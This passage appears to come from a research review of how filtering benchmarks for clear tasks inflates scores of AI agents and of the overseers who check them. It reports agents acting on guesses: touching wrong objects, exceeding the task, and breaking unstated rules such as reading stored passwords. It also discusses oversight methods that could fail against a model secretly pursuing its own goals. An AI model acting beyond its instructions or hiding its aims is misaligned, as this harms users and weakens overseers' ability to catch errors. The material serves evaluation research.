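Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that letting agents ask questions raised scores by up to 74% relative to working from the summary alone, but no model that could ask questions reached more than 89% of its score on the full issues. The model that gained 74% must therefore have lost about half or more of its full-issue score when it had only the summary. The 89% is a share of the full-issue score, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss was recovered. An agent that falls from 60% to 40% and recovers to 50% has 83% of its full-issue score but has regained only half of what it lost.

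Some of that gap comes from the experiment's design. The agents with the full issue also saw the developers' discussion of it, which SWE-bench doesn't normally provide. The simulated user knew which files needed changes, so agents could get help by asking questions that the original issue wouldn't have given them. But the comparison may also understate how much vagueness lowers scores, because an agent may remember the missing details. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in what the summary left out from its own knowledge, and the researchers mention leaked training data as one possible reason for high scores without questions.

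The drops in score that Pu and colleagues report mostly follow from how they chose the tasks. Of the 100 vague tool-use tasks, they picked 50 because agents had always failed them without the missing detail. An agent that kept failing those and solved all the rest would score 50%, and the five models scored between 39% and 47%. For SWE-Bench Pro, they picked 31 of the 100 tasks this way, so such an agent would score 69%, and the four models scored between 69% and 79%. A different mix of tasks would have given a different average drop. We can't use these drops in the selection-bias formula, but they are still useful for comparing how models respond to the same missing details.

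The results from Stoisser and colleagues are closer to what the formula requires, if an evaluator expects similar ambiguity in practice. Suppose 30% of a company's requests are unclear in this way about which column to predict. GPT-5.4 loses 0.29 on such tasks, so its score on clear tasks would overstate its performance by about 9 points. If it could ask one question, the loss would be 0.09 and the overstatement about 3 points.

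But that loss doesn't measure poor judgement about data, because the researchers made the decoy as plausible as the real target, and even a highly skilled agent couldn't tell which column they meant. They say the agent should notice the ambiguity and ask rather than guess. If the evaluator gave credit for any defensible choice, much of the loss would disappear.

Vagueness can also change which model looks best. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the full tasks but ranked fourth and fifth out of five on average on the vague ones. A benchmark of clear tasks would have led a user with vague requests to choose the wrong models. The agents got no reply to their questions, so a model could lose credit for stopping to ask. That doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because the models' average order stayed the same when the researchers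 estimated how much answers would have helped.

### Acting on a guess

A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish an agent that stops because it is unsure from one that goes ahead and does damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures what agents change. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. Each kind has 32 versions that differ in how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the object, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. A program compares the system before and after each run and records whether the agent carried out the intended action, touched the wrong object, or did more than the task required.

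When agents acted, they touched the wrong object or did too much in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. Including runs in which they didn't act, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. How clearly the instruction identified the object mattered most. When it identified the object uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

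The missing constraints in the study by Huang and colleagues produced a similar result. Agents finished the task in 77.5% of these runs, slightly more often than with the full instructions, but they broke an unstated rule every time they finished, so their success rate was 0%. As with the git clone, it is unclear how much of this failure is the agents' fault. An agent should perhaps know not to read stored passwords without permission, but some rules about which data source to use are impossible to guess. An evaluator would need to identify which rules a competent person would infer.

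### Scoring the questions

A benchmark can penalise good behaviour if it lets agents ask but doesn't answer. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by estimating what a reply would have been worth. Let $J$ be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked for clarification. They replaced the result of each run with

$$J^{\text{clar}}=(1-C)J+CF,$$

where $F$ is the success rate of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. Runs without a question keep their result, and runs with one get the full-information average. This assumes that the reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

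On that assumption, letting agents ask questions recovers 24 of the 64 points lost when the goal is missing, but only 3.2 of the 76.5 lost when the constraints are. Agents rarely asked about missing constraints. If the runs in which they asked were otherwise typical, the 3.2-point gain implies that they asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints. An agent without a goal usually has nothing to work towards, but it can work without a constraint and not notice that one is missing.

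If every question is answered, by contrast, an agent can ask about everything without penalty. Evaluators can detect this by also using the full version of each task, where questions are probably unnecessary. Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a full or a summarised issue and let them ask questions. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about roughly 8% of the full issues but failed to ask about 44% of the summarised ones. When the prompt strongly encouraged questions, these rates fell to 3% and 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, so its accuracy was 50%.

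Prompts did not reliably get agents to ask only when needed in the data-science tasks either. When Stoisser and colleagues told agents to be sparing with questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94% of the tasks with an unclear target and on none of the clear ones. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.4 asked no questions on the tasks with a missing scoring measure. A more permissive prompt led agents to ask more often on both ambiguous and clear tasks. Most of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions on the prediction tasks were about style.

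An evaluator who knows what a user's time is worth can subtract the cost of questions from the score:

$$U=S-\kappa q,$$

where $S$ is the average task score, $q$ is the average number of questions per run, and $\kappa$ is the cost of one question as a fraction of the value of a completed task. An experiment by Pu and colleagues shows how this could work. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting alongside, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only if necessary. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The attentive user's answers raised its average partial-credit score by 25.6 points, and the executive's raised it by 16.7.

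The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points over 300 runs, equivalent to about 27 completed tasks, or roughly one task for every five questions. They were worthwhile only if a completed task was worth more to the user than the effort of answering about five questions.

Pu and colleagues also report the gain per question, but that ratio can be high for an agent that rarely asks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ratio of all on a set of simulated office tasks, where its success rate rose by 4.8 points. GPT-5.2's ratio on SWE-Bench Pro was a third of that, though questions raised its success rate by 22 points.

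These experiments also depend on a user who knows the answer. In the scikit-learn task, asking the person who reported the problem would not have helped, because the developers chose the warning's wording later. A simulated user with access to the hidden tests could give the wording, but that would reveal part of the solution. Letting agents ask works best for details that a real user knows but has left out.

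### Natural and artificial vagueness

A pair measures the effect of the information that researchers chose to remove, which may differ from what users leave out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with SWE-bench issues that OpenAI's annotators had marked as underspecified. The real issues contained more code, error messages, file references, steps for reproducing the problem, links, and half-finished thoughts. No feature was more common in the summaries, which mostly just had less detail. Some real issues are equally bare, including one that contains little more than a statement that a SymPy function needs text output.

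An agent can use an error message to find the fault even if the reporter never says what should happen instead, so the summaries probably exaggerate how much typical vagueness lowers performance. The researchers didn't test agents on the real issues because those have no verified complete version to compare against, which they needed to tell how much of a failure came from the missing information.

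In a later study, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed the kinds of information that real issues lack. They read annotators' comments on 112 vague issues and sorted the gaps into six categories. For example, 37% lacked implementation details and 12% lacked steps for reproducing the problem. GPT-5 then rewrote clear issues to leave out one or more of these categories. Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, solved 23.7% of 700 rewritten issues, compared with 43.8% when given the full text. On a set of 500, it solved 36.8% after a small model trained to ask questions had asked an average of three. If the two sets are similar, asking questions recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

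The rewrites are more realistic than plain summaries, but the researchers removed categories of information at random rather than in proportion to how often real reporters omit them. This matters because some omissions seem to do more harm than others. Missing error information was most strongly associated with failure, though the differences between categories were not statistically clear. An evaluator could estimate the loss for each category separately and weight it by how often real requests omit that category.

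The way a task leaves out information also matters. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially hard for agents, which often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail entirely could make the gap easier to notice. Huang and colleagues instead found that agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. The two studies used different tasks and changed them in different ways, so neither result settles whether vague or missing information does more harm in real requests.

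Evaluators can also make pairs in the other direction, by starting with a vague description and adding what it lacks. Some of these pairs already exist because Dan and colleagues added missing requirements to 119 descriptions when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Running agents on the old and new versions, with the same tests for both, would measure how much unintended gaps lower agents' scores. The tests would still reject some reasonable solutions to the original versions, so an evaluator would also have to review the failures to see which were the agent's fault.

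## Whether results on clear tasks hold for open-ended agentic work

Paired variants show how much a missing detail hurts an agent's performance, but open-ended work differs from benchmark tasks in other ways. There may be no test to run, other people may be changing the same files, and some mistakes can't be undone. Agents that do well on the tasks a filter keeps may do worse on such work, and the people and models that check their work may do worse too. Filtering would then overstate how well both agents and overseers perform in actual use.

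### Messy tasks in METR's time-horizon study

The METR study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues also rated about 100 software and research tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real work harder for AI. Two contractors and a researcher labelled which factors applied to each task, and the number that applied was the task's messiness score.

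A few of the factors concern ambiguity. One applies when the instructions don't make clear how the work will be scored, and this affects what the agent should do. Another applies when an agent could meet every stated condition and still produce something useless, such as a language model that takes a minute to generate each token. Other factors, such as a limited number of guesses or an opponent that exploits weak play, have little to do with ambiguity, so a task can be messy and still be clear.

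Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The messiness score adds all its factors together, so this figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from ambiguity.

The tasks were also fairly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If success kept falling by about 8 percentage points for each point of messiness, it would be 47 percentage points lower at a score of 9 than on the average task, but the study had no tasks in that range to check this.

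The slope may also be too steep. Kwa and colleagues chose the messiness factors partly because they seemed to cause trouble for the models of the time, and they warn that adjustments based on messiness will work less well for much older or newer models. The most capable model in the study was o3, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes. By January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

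Newer models may interpret some kinds of loose wording better. On a task about the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o considered only buildings completed that year, while o1-preview interpreted the question as intended. But a model that interprets wording well still can't supply a detail that nobody could infer. Kwa and colleagues also found that even the best models often failed to look for available information.

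METR also tested agents on issues from its own internal code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on these issues than the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A benchmark timed with outsiders can therefore overstate how well an agent would replace someone who already knows the code, even if every task is clear.

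### The rate of improvement on messy tasks

On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier ones was slower or had levelled off. If the gap between clear and ambiguous tasks also stays constant, so does the bias from filtering, $w(c-a)$, and filtered scores would be too high but would still rise at the right rate.

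Forecasts depend more on the rate of improvement than on the starting level. A model with a 39-minute horizon needs about eight doublings to reach a month of work, which would take 4.8 years if the horizon doubles every 218 days. A true horizon half as long would add only 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8. Even the larger drop in METR's maintainer study, from 50 minutes to 8, would add only about 1.6 years.

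The evidence that models improve equally fast on messier and less messy tasks is limited. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores, so the messier tasks that take under an hour were probably only moderately messy. Splitting about 100 tasks by both length and messiness also leaves small groups, so a real difference could go unnoticed.

Equal gains in percentage points may not mean equal growth in time horizons either. Kwa and colleagues model the probability of success as

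$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon, $t$ is the time a person takes, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In an invented example, success rises from 30% to 70% on clear tasks and from 10% to 50% on messy ones. Both gains are 40 points, but with the same $\beta$, the second requires about 1.3 times as many doublings of $h$.

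Gains on clear and messy tasks also can't stay equal once models approach the maximum score on the clear ones. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified are already above 95%. At that level, a filtered benchmark will show little further progress even if agents are still improving quickly on messier work.

METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, written by one of the time-horizon study's main authors, raises a more serious objection. AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, so benchmark tasks of this kind are likely to overstate performance on real work unless they are more realistic than the companies' training tasks. The time-horizon study scored all its tasks automatically, including the messy ones, so comparing them with each other can't show whether progress is slower on tasks that no program can grade. METR's maintainer study did use human judgement,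 but its estimate of the difference in yearly improvement was too imprecise to settle the question.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks OpenAI had filtered for clarity. Across six models, time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Inaccurate estimates of task length are a more likely explanation for the faster doubling than the filtering is. Four tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating how long easy tasks take makes weaker models' horizons too short, which makes the trend too steep.

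Evaluators who want to measure very high reliability will find it hard to avoid filtering. According to METR, measuring a model's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks kept every model's success rate below 98%, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. But a filter that also removed the unusual tasks on which agents fail would make the agents look more reliable than they are.

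### Known answers in oversight experiments

Research on overseers relies even more on clear tasks. Sandwiching experiments, in which experts judge how well non-experts have supervised a model, work only on questions that the experts can judge reliably. In debate experiments, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers need to know the correct answer to measure how often the judge is right.

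Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe how earlier debate experiments gave the debaters an advantage over the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used more capable models as debaters or let the debaters reason before answering. These methods imitate the difficulty of supervising a more capable system, but they don't create questions on which experts would disagree.

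Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment on 100 of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and some of the models it heard from had a calculator that it lacked. The researchers measured how much more an agent gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}.$$

The agent score difference (ASD) is $\ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is 0.29, so an agent scores higher by arguing for the true answer. Debate did best on this measure. Consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single agent, did worse than leaving the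 judge to decide alone.

The measure doesn't work for an open question. If both answers are defensible, the evaluator has to call one true, and choosing the other would turn +0.29 into −0.29. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a method may do well in such experiments but only in areas where the right answer is available.

They also show how a judge can score well without checking anything. On a sample of GSM8K questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right equally often. Likewise, an overseer that accepts every solution is right exactly as often as the agent is. Filtering can therefore raise the overseer's score just by keeping tasks on which agents succeed. Removing the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged would raise the top submissions' average on SWE-bench Verified by about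 13 points. An overseer that accepted every solution would gain just as much when measured against the benchmark's own tests, but its Youden's $J$ would stay at zero because it never rejects anything.

How much an agreement filter inflates a more careful overseer's score depends on how many contested questions it removes. Suppose experts split 60% to 40% on 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and each expert is right 95% of the time on the rest. If an overseer gives an acceptable verdict on 90% of the clear questions and 60% of the contested ones, the overall score is 81%.

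| Questions kept | Share contested | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 81% |
| Two experts agree | 20% | 84% |
| Three experts agree | 12% | 86% |
| Only the clear ones | 0% | 90% |

Requiring two experts to agree leaves many contested questions in the set, indistinguishable from the settled ones, because two experts will often give the same answer by chance even when experts in general disagree.

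### Research questions that experts dispute

Some important work may have no clear version to test overseers on. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss using AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Many proposals for supervising such agents break a difficult question into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of these smaller questions will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree.

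Experts could agree on every result of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model and still disagree about how far those results bear on whether a different, more advanced model is secretly pursuing its own goals. The main methods for supervising work by breaking it into parts assume that one person can judge each part correctly.

An overseer could also judge each piece of evidence correctly but be overconfident in the conclusion it draws from all of them. For example, ten papers may each give good evidence that a model is safe, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results. Testing the overseer on separate, clear questions wouldn't reveal this error.

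Bowkis and colleagues say decomposition still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in alignment research. They also point out that people can reliably judge some tasks without clear criteria, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A filter that removed every task without written criteria would discard those too.

They suggest two ways to test overseers on hard judgements. In the first, non-experts supervise work that experts can check, as in sandwiching. This again leaves out questions that experts can't settle. The second uses completed research projects whose results the model didn't see in training. Because the later results supply the answers, researchers could include questions that experts disputed at the time, but the test would still cover only projects that reached a clear result.

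### People checking a coding agent

Researchers can also plant errors themselves, so that they know which work is wrong without relying on expert agreement. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) did this with 36 people who each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in another two, and had an error that the checks missed in the last two. Each task came with a full list of requirements, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

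Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that the checks missed (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond running the supplied checks to check the code, but often did nothing that could have exposed the error. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, but rerunning the example in the instructions wouldn't. Participants found evidence that exposed the error in 35 cases, recognised the error in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors in other ways.

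Ambiguity can't explain these failures, because the requirements were explicit. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the errors, depending on the task, so even on clear tasks an overseer's score depends heavily on which errors the evaluator includes. In open-ended work, people would also have to decide what the requirements are before testing them. The study doesn't measure how many more errors they would miss.

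Other features of the experiment may have made people more alert than they would be at work. Two-thirds of the tasks contained an error, and participants saw their results after the first three. They fixed 28% of the errors that the checks missed in the first round and 51% in the second. When such an error came right after a task with a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24, but when a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this difference as tentative because those 11 cases came from only six people. If it holds up, people who see long runs of good work from an agent will miss more errors than the study suggests. But some participants said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher.

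Planted errors may also differ from the ones agents make on their own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an agent to win human approval leaves mainly errors that people don't notice. If so, an overseer may catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

### The pairs that PADMÉ's filter rejected

Chang and colleagues provide some evidence that filtering does more than keep the easy cases. They used two small models to remove pairs of customer-service runs that seemed to be labelled the wrong way round. Filtering raised the labels' agreement with the human majority from 73% to 85% but barely changed the annotators' average confidence.

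The annotators also disagreed almost as much about the kept pairs as about the full set. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, rose only from 0.35 to 0.38. Alpha should have risen more if the filter had mainly removed contested pairs.

The filtering models' results also show that pairs a model gets right in a direct comparison can still be hard for it when it sees one run at a time, as it would in ordinary use. The first filtering model had compared the two runs in every kept pair and chosen the one labeled better. When it later scored each run separately, it gave the better run a higher score in only 62% of pairs. About three-quarters of the remaining pairs were ties, which counted as mistakes, and in the rest it scored the worse run higher. The second filtering model gave the better run a higher score in 81% of pairs.

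The confidence figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be. In the coding study, people were nearly as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one, so confidence can be a poor guide to difficulty. Confidence was more informative in PADMÉ, where annotators agreed more on pairs that all three felt certain about. But Chang and colleagues say that, with their sample, they could reliably detect a difference in confidence between kept and removed pairs only if the difference was at least about 0.2.

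The second filtering model may have removed some pairs that were difficult but correctly labelled. It rejected 10 of the pairs that people had reviewed, and the human majority agreed with the label on 8 of them. Annotators were less confident about these 10 pairs than about the kept ones (1.30 out of 2, compared with 1.51), but with so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance.

The filter also favoured the kinds of pairs on which overseers do well:

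| What the overseer had to judge | Generated pairs that the filter kept | Average accuracy of 25 overseers on kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 70% | 80% |
| Whether the customer's problem was solved | 59% | 68% |
| Clarity of communication | 52% | 62% |

Chang and colleagues reduced this effect by generating new runs to replace rejected pairs, with up to two more attempts for each, which left the three categories almost the same size. Weighting them equally would lower the 25 overseers' average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.8%. Bias within a category is still possible, since a replacement pair may be easier to judge than the one it replaced.

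Better labels would raise an overseer's score even if the filter removed no hard pairs. Suppose an overseer agrees with the human majority on 85% of pairs, both among those the filter keeps and among those it removes, and its disagreements are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. The overseer would match 66% of the unfiltered labels and 74% of the filtered ones, and the 8-point increase would come entirely from removing bad labels. A higher score after filtering therefore does not by itself show that filtering makes overseers look better than they are.

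### Testing the same overseers on kept and removed tasks

ScopeBench provides a partial comparison on agent work. Its judge's score would rise from 91% to 98.5% if only the runs on which annotators were unanimous were counted. But split votes decided the reference answers for contested runs, so some of the increase could come from removing doubtful reference answers.

A better test would start with a random sample of the tasks people give to agents. Agents would attempt all of them, and the researchers would not plant any errors. Reviewers would apply the ambiguity filter to the task descriptions and grading rules before seeing the agents' work or the overseers' verdicts, and the researchers would keep the removed tasks as a separate group. The overseers would then judge the work on both groups without knowing which group each task belonged to.

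A separate panel of experts would review work from the kept and removed tasks in the same way. Each expert would record every verdict they found reasonable, and the panel would discuss any disagreements that looked like mistakes. The researchers could compare how often each overseer gave an acceptable verdict in each group. They should also report how often random verdicts would be acceptable in each group, since open questions are easier to get right by chance.

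Scoring the same verdicts against the original reference answers would help explain the result. If the overseer does worse on removed tasks than on kept ones by the original answers, but equally well on both by the panel's, the filter mainly removed tasks with bad reference answers. If it also does worse on removed tasks by the panel's answers, the filter removed tasks that are hard for the overseer, and the filtered score overstates how well it would do in use. The researchers would also need to compare sensitivity and specificity, in case the agents did better work on the kept tasks.

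Such a study would be expensive. If the overseer's true accuracy were 85% on kept tasks and 75% on removed ones, the researchers would need about 250 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If three experts each spent an hour on every task, the reviews alone would take 1,500 hours.

PADMÉ's data could provide a first estimate with less work. People have already judged 150 of its pairs, 104 that the filter kept and 46 that it rejected. Running the 25 overseers on the rejected pairs and scoring both groups against the human majority would remove the effect of the bad labels. For a single overseer that is right about 70% of the time, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so only a large gap would be detectable. Having people judge 250 pairs of each kind would reduce the margin to about 8 points. This would test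 only PADMÉ's filter and customer-service tasks, on runs in which the researchers had told the agent how well to behave.
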